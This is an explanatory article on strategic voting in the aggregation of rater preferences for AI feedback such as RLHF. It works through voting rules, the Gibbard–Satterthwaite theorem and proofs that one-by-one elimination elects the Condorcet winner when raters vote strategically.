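# Strategic voting in the aggregation of preferences for AI feedback

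## What does it mean to aggregate raters' preferences by voting, and to manipulate the vote?

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences to get a better result. Voting theorists know it from elections and committees, but it also matters in artificial intelligence, where developers combine many judgements about how an AI system should behave into a single result. A rater is a person or AI system that gives these judgements. A candidate is anything a rater judges, such as a model's response, a written principle or a statement meant to represent a group's views. Raters often want different things, so the method that combines their judgements works as a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one. A rater who understands the rule may gain by misreporting their preferences.

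Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey its use in AI training in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They point out that the usual methods treat disagreement among raters as noise around one correct answer. This is reasonable when raters share a standard and make mistakes in applying it, but when they hold different values, there is no single correct answer, and training determines whose view prevails.

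### Where AI developers combine votes

The main case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards a reward estimated from raters' judgements. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers gather many such labels and fit a reward model, a second model that gives every response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of response y, the probability that a rater prefers y to another response z is

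$$P(y \text{ preferred to } z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting finds the scores that make the raters' labels most probable. Suppose ten raters compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first. On these labels alone, the first response leads by the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85 points. If one of the seven changes sides, the lead drops to about 0.41. A real reward model learns from many prompts at once, so a single label rarely affects the scores this directly. Small errors can still matter, because Halpern and colleagues observe that strong optimisation in the last step can turn a slight difference in score into a large shift in the model's output.

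Some developers ask a rater to rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six labels. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose a more open form of voting, in which a jury of raters ranks the same responses and an explicit voting rule merges the rankings before any reward model learns from them.

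Votes can also decide which principles guide the judgements. In constitutional AI, a model compares responses using a list of principles written by people, and projects such as Collective Constitutional AI have asked the public for those principles. Other projects help a group converge on a shared statement. On public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns many such votes into a ranking of models. Developers have a commercial interest in where their own models rank.

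### Majorities and cycles

A rater submits a ballot, which can be one name, a set of names, a ranking or a list of grades. A majority prefers candidate A to candidate B if more raters rank A above B than B above A. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that wins this comparison against every other candidate. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French theorist who argued that such a candidate should win.

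There may be no candidate that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose three raters judge three answers to a medical question, where A is brief, B is cautious and C is detailed. The first rater ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a majority cycle. Whichever answer wins, two of the three raters prefer the same other answer to it.

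If we add a rude answer, D, that all three raters put last, D loses to every other answer and is not part of the cycle. The top cycle consists of the candidates that beat every other candidate by majority, directly or through a chain of majority wins. In this example it contains A, B and C, since A, for instance, beats C through B. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only member of the top cycle. A rule that always elects from the top cycle therefore elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and otherwise at least avoids candidates like D.

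How often cycles occur is an empirical question. In a primer on Condorcet voting, the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government reports that virtually all real-world elections have a Condorcet winner, and that voters in partisan elections largely line up from left to right. This may not carry over to AI feedback, because raters may weigh accuracy, tone, length and caution differently, and those tastes need not line up on one scale.

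### Five voting rules

The same ballots can produce different winners under different rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality, each rater names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. A wins with 8 votes, although 13 of the 21 raters put A last.

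The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below it on each ballot. B wins with 44 points, against 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D.

Instant runoff eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers each of those ballots to its next remaining candidate, and repeats until one candidate holds a majority. It eliminates D first, then C. C's six ballots go to B, which beats A by 13 to 8.

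Approval voting lets each rater approve any number of candidates and elects the one with the most approvals. The winner depends on how many candidates each rater approves as well as on the rankings. In this example, A wins if everyone approves only their first choice, but B wins if everyone approves their top two.

Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the best record of wins and losses in one-to-one majority contests. C wins because it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7.

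C is also the Condorcet winner, and of the rules above only Copeland's is certain to elect it from these rankings. A rule is Condorcet consistent under sincere voting if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists and every rater reports truthfully. People have long disagreed about whether a rule should do this. Borda's defenders think the size of each majority should count, and here C beats B by a single vote while all 21 raters prefer B to D. Condorcet's defenders reply that if B wins, a majority would vote to replace it with C. The usual test of resistance to manipulation is based on Condorcet's view because that view clearly defines which option the majority wanted.

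### Honest and strategic ballots

Everything so far assumes sincere voting, in which raters report their true preferences on every ballot. A strategic voter casts whichever ballot gives her the best final result, which may or may not be her sincere one.

Suppose five raters rank four responses under the Borda count. Three rank them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. If everyone votes honestly, A, the majority's first choice, wins by 13 points to 12. But if one of the two who favour B submits B, C, D, A instead, A drops to 11 points and B wins with the same 12. Voting theorists call this burying, which means ranking a strong rival lower than one truly does in order to defeat it.

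The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, applies to any deterministic voting rule (one that leaves nothing to chance) that accepts every possible combination of rankings, always returns one winner, and allows at least three different candidates to win. Either such a rule has a dictator, a rater whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or, for some combination of true rankings, some rater can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

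The condition about three possible winners matters for RLHF because a reward model pools labels from many pairs. Nobody gains by lying in a majority vote between two candidates, which is what a single pairwise label resembles. But when labels are pooled, a rater who wants B to come out on top may have reason to mark A as worse than C, against her own opinion, because the false label lowers A's score. Learning a voting rule from data doesn't avoid the problem, since the theorem also applies to learned deterministic rules, as An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. For RLHF as a whole, where the possible responses are practically unlimited and the model changes while the labels come in, they treat the classical impossibility theorems as warnings, not as conclusive results.

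The theorem shows that a rater can gain by lying under some combination of preferences, but not how common such combinations are, which varies by rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by the mathematician Donald Saari that, among rules that award points by rank, the Borda count has the fewest situations in which a small share of voters can change the outcome. The theorem also doesn't show whether a rater could work out which lie would help. In the Borda example, the rater has to know that A and B are the front-runners and that the race is close. Conitzer and colleagues grant that not knowing other raters' preferences or the rule itself may weaken the incentive to lie, but they warn against relying on this, much as security engineers warn against relying on secrecy.

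Manipulation is not always harmful, either. In another example from the encyclopedia, five voters rank four candidates, and C wins the Borda count with 10 points to A's 9. One voter, who truly ranks A first and C second, moves C to last place, and A wins. A would beat each of the other candidates three to two in a head-to-head vote, so the false ballot elected the Condorcet winner, who would have lost under honest voting.

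### Strategic feedback in AI training

The worry about strategic voting reached AI alignment through work on reward models. In December 2023, *Distributional Preference Learning* showed that standard preference learning combines differing judgements the way a Borda count does, and that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport. After a workshop in Berkeley that month, Conitzer and colleagues included strategic feedback in a broader list of questions that social choice theory could help alignment researchers answer.

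Their example uses a rating scale from 0 to 10. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If she reports honestly, the average is 5. If she reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to her true rating. Conitzer and colleagues call this overreporting, though "exaggeration" may be a better word, since the false rating is lower than the true one. Using the median, or middle rating, removes this incentive because the median is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0. For a rater who only wants the group's rating to be close to her own, the median is strategyproof, meaning that no false report can help her, whatever the others report.

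That proviso matters because a rater may care less about the rating of each response than about which response wins. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. B wins with a median of 3, against 2 for A and C. One voter has graded A at 2 and B at 0. If she raises her grade for A to 4, A's median rises to 4 and A wins. Raters in AI training may well resemble this voter. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that they care about the estimated reward only because it affects how the finished model behaves.

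A rater may give a false report because she is tired or because she is voting strategically. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, lists annotator fatigue separately from strategic annotation. A tired rater may click at random. Independent errors like these tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, and better pay or shorter sessions may reduce them. A strategic rater's false reports all push the result in the same direction, and they become more effective when she takes more care.

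An attacker may not care which response wins. If he flips labels simply to spoil a model, a voting rule cannot give him a reason to be honest, so stopping him takes other defences, such as screening raters or limiting each rater's influence. Strategic raters do care which response wins, which makes their behaviour partly predictable, and the designer of a voting rule can use this. In practice, the two can be hard to distinguish. Conitzer and colleagues mention participants who vote several times under different accounts, which someone with a sincere interest in the result might do as readily as an attacker.

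A designer who expects strategic raters can pursue either of two aims. One is to give raters no reason to misreport, so that the developer can trust their ballots. The median achieves this for raters who want only to bring the group's rating near their own, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits when this is possible. The other aim is to get a good result even if raters are dishonest. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns whether ballots are honest, not which candidate wins when everyone votes strategically. Rules that remove one candidate per round, with a fresh vote each time, take this second approach. Under suitable assumptions, strategic raters using these rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, even if many of their ballots are false.

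## How does eliminating one candidate per round elect the Condorcet winner?

*Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency* (Bag, Sabourian and Winter, 2009) shows that eliminating candidates one by one leads strategic raters to the Condorcet winner. The paper starts with the simplest rule, weakest-link voting, and extends the result to many others. The full proofs are in an earlier working paper by the same economists, *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* (2007).

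The result depends on raters looking ahead. Only two candidates remain in the last round, so nobody gains by lying there, and raters who know one another's preferences can predict the winner of every possible final. They can then work out who would eventually win after each possible elimination in the round before, when three candidates remain, and so on back to the first round. If the Condorcet winner is about to be eliminated, a majority can see that the eventual winner would be a candidate they like less, and they can still vote to keep the Condorcet winner in.

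### Weakest-link voting

In weakest-link voting, each rater votes for one candidate per round, and the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated. A fixed order of the candidates settles any tie for last place. With k candidates, voting takes k − 1 rounds.

Instant runoff also eliminates the lowest candidate each round, but it uses rankings that raters submit once. Under weakest-link voting, a rater can vote for B in the first round and for A in the second, even though B is still in the contest. No single ranking could produce both votes. This freedom matters because a vote only helps a candidate survive that round, and the candidate most worth protecting can change as others are eliminated.

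Conservative members of the British Parliament used roughly this method in 2001 and 2005 to cut the field of candidates for party leader to two, after which the wider party membership chose between them. The 2005 vote that gave London the 2012 Olympic Games followed the same course. Moscow went out first, then New York, Madrid and Paris. (The Olympic rule also ends the contest as soon as one city has a majority, but no city had one before the last round.)

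Madrid fell from 32 votes in the second round to 31 in the third, even though New York's elimination had freed 16 votes. If a fixed group votes sincerely, a surviving candidate never loses votes, because voters who favour it keep voting for it. The press explained the drop by saying that members had changed their minds about Madrid. Bag, Sabourian and Winter reply in a 2005 draft of *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* that members with fixed preferences could have produced exactly these totals by voting strategically. The totals don't prove that they did, and the group of voters was not quite the same, since the number of votes rose from 100 to 103 between the two rounds.

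### Three raters and four candidates

Bag and colleagues introduce the argument with an example in which three raters know one another's rankings.

| Rater | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | y, x, z, w |
| 2 | z, x, y, w |
| 3 | w, x, z, y |

Nobody ranks x first, but x is the Condorcet winner. Raters 2 and 3 prefer it to y, raters 1 and 3 prefer it to z, and raters 1 and 2 prefer it to w.

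Sincere voting eliminates x in the first round because rater 1 votes for y, rater 2 for z and rater 3 for w. The other three candidates then tie with one vote each, and the tie-breaking order decides which of them is eliminated next. If it is z, y beats w in the final; otherwise, z wins. Either way, two of the three raters prefer x to the winner.

Strategic raters reason backward from the final round. With two candidates left, a rater can do no better than to vote for the one she prefers, so the majority's choice wins. Here x beats every other candidate, z beats y and w, and y beats w.

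With three candidates left, each rater can work out which final would follow each elimination. Suppose y, z and w remain. If z survives this round, it wins the final, whoever the opponent is. If z goes out, y wins. The round is therefore really a choice between z and y, whatever names the raters write down. Raters 2 and 3 prefer z to y, so both vote for z, which survives with at least two of the three votes. The same reasoning settles every group of three:

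| Candidates left | Winner | Winner if that candidate went out now | Raters who vote to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | z | 1 and 3 |
| x, y, w | x | y | 2 and 3 |
| x, z, w | x | z | 1 and 3 |
| y, z, w | z | y | 2 and 3 |

If x is eliminated in round one, z will win from the remaining three candidates. If y, z or w is eliminated instead, x will win. The first round is therefore a choice between x and z, and raters 1 and 3 both vote for x because they prefer it. Rater 2 wants x eliminated because z is her favourite, but she cannot bring that about with one vote against two. If she votes for z, then y and w tie with no votes and one of them is eliminated. Raters 1 and 3 vote for x again in the second round, and x wins the final by two votes to one.

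In round one, both of x's supporters vote against their true first choices, which are y for rater 1 and w for rater 3, because honest votes would have led to z, which each ranks third. Their false votes elect x, which a majority prefers to each alternative.

The example is easier than the general case because its majority preferences contain no cycle, so every group of remaining candidates has a Condorcet winner and each elimination leads to one clear result. In *Selecting the Condorcet Winner* (2008), Michael Peress separately found that, under mild conditions, a multi-stage runoff elects the Condorcet winner as the only equilibrium outcome. Bag and colleagues note that a 2004 version of his work assumed a Condorcet winner in every group of candidates. Their own proof also has to cover votes in which removing the Condorcet winner leaves a cycle among the other candidates.

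### What counts as an equilibrium

To predict how strategic raters will vote, game theorists usually start from Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each rater, in which no rater can get a better result by changing only her own plan. This requirement is far too weak for voting. Suppose x and z reach the final in the example and all three raters vote for z. Raters 1 and 3 prefer x, but neither can change the result alone, so these votes form a Nash equilibrium. Bag and colleagues add three requirements to exclude such cases.

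Subgame perfection requires the plans to form an equilibrium from every point in the vote onwards, including points that the raters never reach. In the example, x is never eliminated, but raters 1 and 3 protect it because they expect that z would win if x were eliminated. Without this requirement, a rater could base her vote on a prediction about later rounds that no sensible group would fulfil.

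Raters must also avoid weakly dominated votes. A vote is weakly dominated if some other vote never gives the rater a worse final result, whatever the others do in that round, and sometimes gives her a better one. This rules out the final above, because for raters 1 and 3, voting for x is never worse than voting for z and is better whenever the other two raters split.

The test applies to one round at a time and treats the raters' behaviour in later rounds as fixed. A more familiar procedure repeatedly deletes dominated plans for the whole game, but it may delete very few. In plurality voting, as Bag and colleagues point out, it may rule out only a rater's vote for her last choice.

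The third requirement is that the equilibrium be Markov, meaning that raters' behaviour in a round depends only on which candidates remain, not on how many votes each candidate received earlier or who cast them.

Take the brief, cautious and detailed medical answers A, B and C that formed a cycle earlier, and add a balanced answer D that every rater ranks second. Nine raters form three equal groups, with the rankings A > D > B > C, B > D > C > A, and C > D > A > B. D is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by six votes to three. If D is eliminated first, the other three form a cycle, and any of them can win in equilibrium. For instance, if nobody votes for C in the next round, no single rater can save C by voting differently, and A then beats B in the final.

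Suppose that the raters' later votes depend on the exact totals from round one. If D is eliminated with five votes for A, two for B and two for C, they elect B; if D is eliminated with any other totals, they elect A. Consider a rater who ranks B first, when the other eight have given five votes to A, one to B and two to C. Voting for B gets her B, while voting for D gets her D at best. Voting for D is therefore no longer a safe choice for her, even though she belongs to the majority that prefers D to A. Under the Markov requirement, eliminating D would always lead to the same winner, say A, so the six raters who prefer D to A could do no better than to vote for D.

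The proof of the Condorcet result relies on the Markov requirement and on the dominance test, applied at every point from the last round backwards. Bag and colleagues remark that the proof never uses the Nash requirement, which they keep mainly to hold one-ballot rules to the same standard. Any Markov equilibrium that passes a stricter and widely used test, trembling-hand perfection, also elects the Condorcet winner. Under this test, each rater's plan must still make sense when others occasionally vote by mistake.

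### Proof that the Condorcet winner survives

In Theorem 1 of the working paper, Bag and colleagues prove that in any Markov equilibrium of weakest-link voting, the Condorcet winner among the candidates remaining at any stage goes on to win, even after surprising eliminations. The proof is by induction on the number of candidates left.

With two candidates, each rater's only undominated vote is for the one she prefers, so the majority's choice wins.

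Next, assume the claim holds whenever j candidates remain, and consider a round with j + 1 candidates, where p is the Condorcet winner. Suppose, for contradiction, that another candidate q ends up winning. Then p must be eliminated in this round, because if it survived, it would still beat every other remaining candidate by majority and, by assumption, would win.

Because p is the Condorcet winner, a majority of raters prefers p to q. For any rater in that majority, how a vote for p compares with a vote for some other candidate r depends on how the others vote.

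1. If p survives even when she votes for r, it also survives when she votes for p, because the switch adds a vote to p and takes one only from r. In both cases p goes on to win.
2. If p goes out when she votes for r, then q wins. The Markov requirement guarantees this, since the same candidates remain whatever the totals were. If she switches to p, either p still goes out and q wins as before, or p survives and wins, which she prefers.

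So a vote for p never leaves her worse off. For it to be weakly dominant, it must also help her in at least one case. Suppose that the other raters give no votes to p or r and at least one vote to every other candidate. If she votes for r, then p is alone on zero and goes out. If she votes for p, then r goes out instead and p wins. This case can arise as long as there are enough other raters to give each of the other candidates a vote. (The working paper has half of the others vote for p and half for r. That works only with two candidates left, since any third candidate would have no votes and go out first.)

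Every rater in the majority therefore votes for p, because any other vote is weakly dominated. This gives p more than half of all votes, so it cannot have the fewest, which contradicts the assumption that it is eliminated. The claim therefore holds for j + 1 candidates and, by induction, for any number.

The proof does not depend on the tie-breaking order, so a developer may choose any fixed order. Bag and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that the argument also applies to other rules that eliminate one candidate per round, as long as a majority can always protect a candidate from elimination.

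### Whether an equilibrium exists

Theorem 1 describes every Markov equilibrium, so it is useful only if at least one exists. Subgame perfection requires raters to vote sensibly at every point in the game, including after the Condorcet winner has been eliminated, even if that never happens in equilibrium. The remaining candidates may then form a cycle, and it is not obvious that each rater's strategy can be a best response to the others'.

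Theorem 2 of the working paper settles this for large enough groups. With n raters and k candidates, weakest-link voting has a Markov equilibrium if

$$n \geq 2k - 1$$

Bag and colleagues construct the equilibrium backwards from the final round. For each group of remaining candidates, they find a set of undominated votes that no rater would want to change alone. In most cases, they give at least two votes to each candidate whose removal would change the final result, so that no single rater can eliminate it. The number of raters therefore has to be about twice the number of candidates. Four candidate responses need at least seven raters, and ten need at least nineteen.

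The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example above has four candidates and only three raters, fewer than the required seven, but still has an equilibrium in which x wins. A small panel may therefore work well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Can a developer rely on the Markov requirement?

Real raters may react to earlier rounds. Someone who sees her candidate lose by one vote may resent those who abandoned it. Bag and colleagues offer a practical and a theoretical defence of the requirement.

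In practice, the organiser can hide the vote totals and announce only which candidate was eliminated. Raters then cannot react to the totals, and the proof no longer needs the Markov requirement, although raters may still react to the order of elimination. The proof fails only if details of the vote that eliminated the Condorcet winner affect who wins in its place. A developer who runs the vote on her own platform can easily withhold these details.

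The theoretical defence assumes that raters slightly prefer simple plans. The group of remaining candidates shrinks every round, so any particular group comes up at most once during an actual vote. If the others follow their equilibrium plans, a rater could therefore choose one vote for each group, regardless of history, and get the same result as with a more detailed plan. In Theorem 6, Bag and colleagues show that if raters ignore history whenever doing so makes no difference to the winner, every equilibrium is Markov. The preference for simplicity can be arbitrarily small, because it only decides between plans with the same result.

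Hiding the totals seems the safer of the two defences for someone designing a vote, because it depends on what the organiser publishes, while the second depends on how raters think about rounds that may never take place.

### When there is no Condorcet winner

Bag and colleagues report that, if preferences are random, a Condorcet winner exists more than 90% of the time with three candidates and about 70% of the time with seven. Raters' preferences are not random, so these figures are only a benchmark, but they suggest that cycles become a more serious concern with more responses.

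Theorem 4 of the working paper covers these cases by showing that the winner in any Markov equilibrium belongs to the top cycle. The proof resembles the previous one. Suppose a candidate w outside the top cycle wins. Then some candidate v beats w by majority, and no chain of majority wins leads from w back to v.

Candidate w can win only if v is eliminated in this round. If another candidate is eliminated instead, then by the induction assumption the eventual winner comes from the top cycle of the remaining candidates, and w is not in that cycle because it lacks a chain of wins over v. A slightly longer argument of the same kind shows that v wins in that case. The round is therefore a choice between v and w, and the majority that prefers v votes to keep v, which contradicts the assumption that w wins.

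The theorem does not determine which of the medical answers A, B and C will win. With nine raters in three equal groups, each answer wins in some equilibrium, as in the earlier example after D's removal.

The top cycle can also contain candidates that nobody should want. A result is Pareto inefficient if every rater prefers some other candidate to the winner. A Condorcet winner can never have this fault, since a majority prefers it to each rival. Without one, weakest-link voting can go wrong, as Bag and colleagues show in their 2005 draft with nine raters, here in three groups, and four candidates:

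| Group of three raters | Ranking, best to worst | Vote in round one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, F, H, G | H |
| 2 | G, E, F, H | G |
| 3 | H, G, E, F | F |

All nine raters prefer E to F, but E receives no votes in round one and is eliminated. In round two, groups 1 and 2 vote for F and group 3 votes for H, so G is eliminated. F then beats H in the final by six votes to three.

None of these votes is weakly dominated, and no rater can improve the result by changing only her own vote. A rater in group 1, for example, has a reason to vote for H, because eliminating H would lead to a win for G, her last choice. If one rater switches to E in round one, E is still eliminated, with one vote against at least two for every other candidate. The top cycle doesn't rule out any candidate, because it contains all four. E beats F and H, F beats H, H beats G, and G beats E and F.

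This is a coordination failure. With the same plans for later rounds, there is another equilibrium in which group 1 votes for H, group 2 for E and group 3 for F. G is eliminated, and E then wins because it beats both F and H. Raters in groups 1 and 3 vote as before. Both results are consistent with the raters' preferences, and the theory does not determine which one a real group would reach.

With three candidates, the winner cannot be someone whom every rater ranks below another candidate. Bag and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose x wins although every rater prefers z to x. Since x is in the top cycle and cannot beat z directly, x must beat the third candidate, y, and y must beat z. But the majority that prefers x to y also prefers z to x, and therefore prefers z to y, which contradicts y beating z.

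### What the results assume

Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. Bag and colleagues assume an odd number of raters so that every one-to-one majority contest has a winner, but a tie-breaker can ensure this for an even number. Ties for last place can be broken at random instead of by a fixed order, provided that raters judge uncertain results by expected utility, the average value to them of the possible winners. The raters must also have strict preferences, with no two candidates equal, which may be unrealistic when they compare near-identical responses.

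Other assumptions limit how a developer could use the method. It assumes that the candidates and the group of raters stay fixed throughout, that all raters vote at the same time in each round, and that each rater cares only about which candidate finally wins. With ten responses, each rater has to vote in nine rounds, which is far more work than marking a single pair. Bag and colleagues accept this extra work for committees and elections with few alternatives, where they think it is unlikely to matter much.

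All the raters must also be strategic. In the three-voter example, x wins if everyone looks ahead but is eliminated first if everyone votes sincerely, so a group with both kinds of rater needs separate analysis. Looking ahead is also demanding, because the theory assumes that raters know which candidate would win from any group of two or more, and ten candidates allow 1,013 such groups. A rater who trusts that the Condorcet winner will win if it survives can skip much of this work, but she still needs to know which candidate would win if it were eliminated.

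That knowledge comes from the strongest assumption, complete information, under which every rater knows every other rater's full ranking. Rater 1 in the example votes for x because she knows z, her third choice, would win if x were eliminated. If she believed y, her favourite, would win instead, she would want x eliminated. Members of a small committee may know one another well enough to predict this, but raters who label responses for an AI developer often work separately and may know nothing about the others.

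Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023), in *Voting with interdependent values*, study voters who lack this information. In their procedure, the alternatives lie along a line, such as from left to right. Voters choose between the two most extreme alternatives that remain, and the loser is eliminated. The organiser must announce the totals before the next vote, because voters on each side use them to learn what the other side wants. This conflicts with the advice to hide the totals. Under weakest-link voting, an organiser who hides them no longer needs the Markov requirement, but she also removes what may be the raters' only source of information about one another. The paper's results don't settle whether announcing the totals would be enough for weakest-link voting to elect the Condorcet winner, because they rely on pairwise votes and on alternatives arranged along a single line.

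## Which other voting rules keep this guarantee, and which lose it?

The proof for weakest-link voting requires each round to have what Bag and colleagues call the majority non-elimination property, but it doesn't require raters to name one candidate each. The property has two parts. First, any majority of raters must be able to keep any remaining candidate in the contest, however everyone else votes. Second, if the majority votes in a way that could let that candidate be eliminated, at least one member must have had a better vote available, meaning one that saves the candidate in every case where her actual vote would have, and in at least one case where it would not.

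The second part matters because raters vote separately. A majority that could save a candidate only by agreeing on a joint plan might fail even if none of its members voted badly. Under this property, the Condorcet winner can be eliminated only if some rater who wanted to keep it cast a weakly dominated vote, which the theory assumes raters never do. The rest of the argument is the same as for weakest-link voting. Every Markov equilibrium of a one-by-one elimination rule with this property elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise a member of the top cycle. The organiser may use a different rule in each round, provided that every round has the property.

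### Elimination by points

Plurality, the Borda count and many other rules award points for each position on a ballot. In an elimination version, raters rank the remaining candidates afresh every round, and the candidate with the lowest total goes out. Suppose J candidates remain, and write s₁ for the points a candidate gets for last place, s₂ for next to last, and so on up to s_J for first place. Bag and colleagues show that the rule has the majority non-elimination property if, in every round with at least three candidates,

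$$\frac{s_1 + s_J}{2} \;\geq\; \frac{s_2 + s_3 + \dots + s_{J-1}}{J-2}$$

The mean of the top and bottom scores must be at least the mean of the scores between them. In the worst case for a candidate c with majority support, a bare majority ranks c first and everyone else ranks it last. Candidate c then earns slightly more per ballot than the mean of the top and bottom scores. If the condition holds, that mean is at least the average for all the candidates, so c finishes above average and cannot be last.

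With four candidates, the condition gives these results:

| Rule | Points, last place to first | Mean of top and bottom | Mean of those between | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Holds |
| Borda count | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Holds |
| Veto voting | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Fails |

Weakest-link voting, the elimination version of plurality, passes easily. The Borda count passes only narrowly, but it does so with any number of candidates because its points are evenly spaced. For example, with four candidates, if five of nine raters put c first and four put it last, c has 15 points and the other three average 13.

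The condition also applies to ballots on which each rater names a fixed number of candidates. That number can be at most half of the candidates remaining. A developer with four responses could ask each rater to name two in the first round, but would have to ask for only one when three are left.

Under veto voting, each rater names the candidate she wants removed, and the candidate with the most vetoes goes out. An example with eleven raters shows how this can go wrong:

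| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | x, y, z |
| 3 | x, z, y |
| 5 | y, z, x |

If all of them veto their last choice, x gets five vetoes and y and z get three each, so x goes out even though six of the eleven raters rank it first. Then y beats z. The six could have saved x by all vetoing y, but a supporter of x who vetoes z hasn't made a mistake. If the others had concentrated their vetoes on z, hers might have been the one that saved x. She also can't save x by switching her veto from z to y, because y would then have only four vetoes. These honest votes therefore also form an equilibrium, and one-by-one veto voting fails under both sincere and strategic voting.

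In the published article, Bag and colleagues name veto voting (which they call negative voting) as the only standard rule whose elimination version lacks the guarantee. Approval voting keeps it, because if more than half the raters approve only c, fewer than half can approve any other candidate. Copeland's rule keeps it because a candidate that a majority ranks first wins all its one-to-one contests. Simpson's rule, which scores each candidate by the number of raters who prefer it to its strongest opponent, also keeps it. A candidate that a majority ranks first scores more than half the number of raters, and every other candidate scores less than half because it loses to that candidate.

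When raters are sincere, these elimination versions differ in whether they can lose the Condorcet winner. Elimination by approvals can lose it if everyone approves only a favourite. Elimination by Copeland or Simpson score always keeps it, because it has the highest score in every round. Elimination by Borda score also keeps it, because a candidate that wins all its one-to-one contests always has more points than average. This difference will matter for groups in which only some raters are strategic.

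### Pairwise votes and the power of the agenda

Legislatures have long used another rule from this family, the amendment procedure. The candidates are put in a fixed order called the agenda. Raters choose between the first two by majority, the winner meets the third, and so on until the agenda ends. *A Foundation for Strategic Agenda Voting* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Masatlioglu, 2012) lists the United States, Britain, Sweden and Finland among the countries that use it. If voters are honest, a Condorcet winner wins every pairing and so is never eliminated, as Electowiki's *Condorcet method* explains.

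*A multistage game representation of sophisticated voting for binary procedures* (McKelvey and Niemi, 1978) is the classic analysis of strategic voters. McKelvey and Niemi study rules that offer only two options in each vote, and solve them backward from the last vote. Once the later votes are settled, each option leads to one known winner, so a rater can do no better than to pick the option whose eventual winner she prefers. The final winner is always in the top cycle, and the analysis doesn't need the Markov assumption. Weakest-link voting is harder to analyse because a rater's best vote can depend on how the others vote when a round has three or more candidates.

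The successive procedure, which the European Parliament and many European countries use, also offers two options at a time. Voters accept or reject the first candidate on the agenda. If a majority accepts it, voting stops; otherwise, they consider the next. Strategic voters elect the Condorcet winner under this procedure too. Honest voters may not, if each accepts only her favourite among the remaining candidates. In the earlier example with three raters and four candidates, nobody ranks the Condorcet winner x first, so all three would reject it.

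*Selecting the Condorcet Winner* adds a multi-stage rule called nominate-two, and Peress finds the same result for it as for his multi-stage runoff. Bag and colleagues identify the multi-stage runoff as weakest-link voting under another name, so it is not an additional rule.

The order of the agenda can change the result of strategic voting when there is a majority cycle, but not when there is a Condorcet winner. In the cycle of three medical answers from the first section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the raters first choose between A and B, and the winner then meets C. Since A would lose to C and B would beat it, the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. The two raters who prefer B to C therefore vote for B. One of them ranks A first but votes against it to keep C from winning.

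B wins because C is last on the agenda. If the raters had voted honestly, A would have won the first vote and C the second. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that, with strategic voters, the last candidate on a pairwise agenda never wins a three-way cycle. The candidate that beats it wins instead. Under the successive procedure, the first candidate on the agenda wins the cycle. Someone who sets the agenda and knows which answer the majority prefers in each pair can therefore make any of the three answers win. For instance, to elect A in pairwise voting, she puts B last.

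A developer who orders the responses herself would have this power. She could give it up by drawing the order at random, but chance would then decide the winner when there is a cycle. Weakest-link voting has no agenda, and Bag and colleagues point out that it treats all candidates alike except in breaking ties. In a cycle, though, it can elect a candidate that every rater ranks below the same other candidate, which pairwise voting with strategic raters never does. I would put more weight on the agenda problem when the organiser has a stake in the result, as a company ranking its own models does.

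### Why one ballot is not enough

Plurality voting is the simplest example of what goes wrong when raters vote only once. With three copies of each rater in the earlier example, three rank the candidates y, x, z, w, three rank them z, x, y, w, and three rank them w, x, z, y. The Condorcet winner is still x. If all nine vote for the same candidate, whether x or z, that candidate wins and no single rater can change the result. The same is true if the first six vote for y and the other three for z, in which case y wins by six votes to three.

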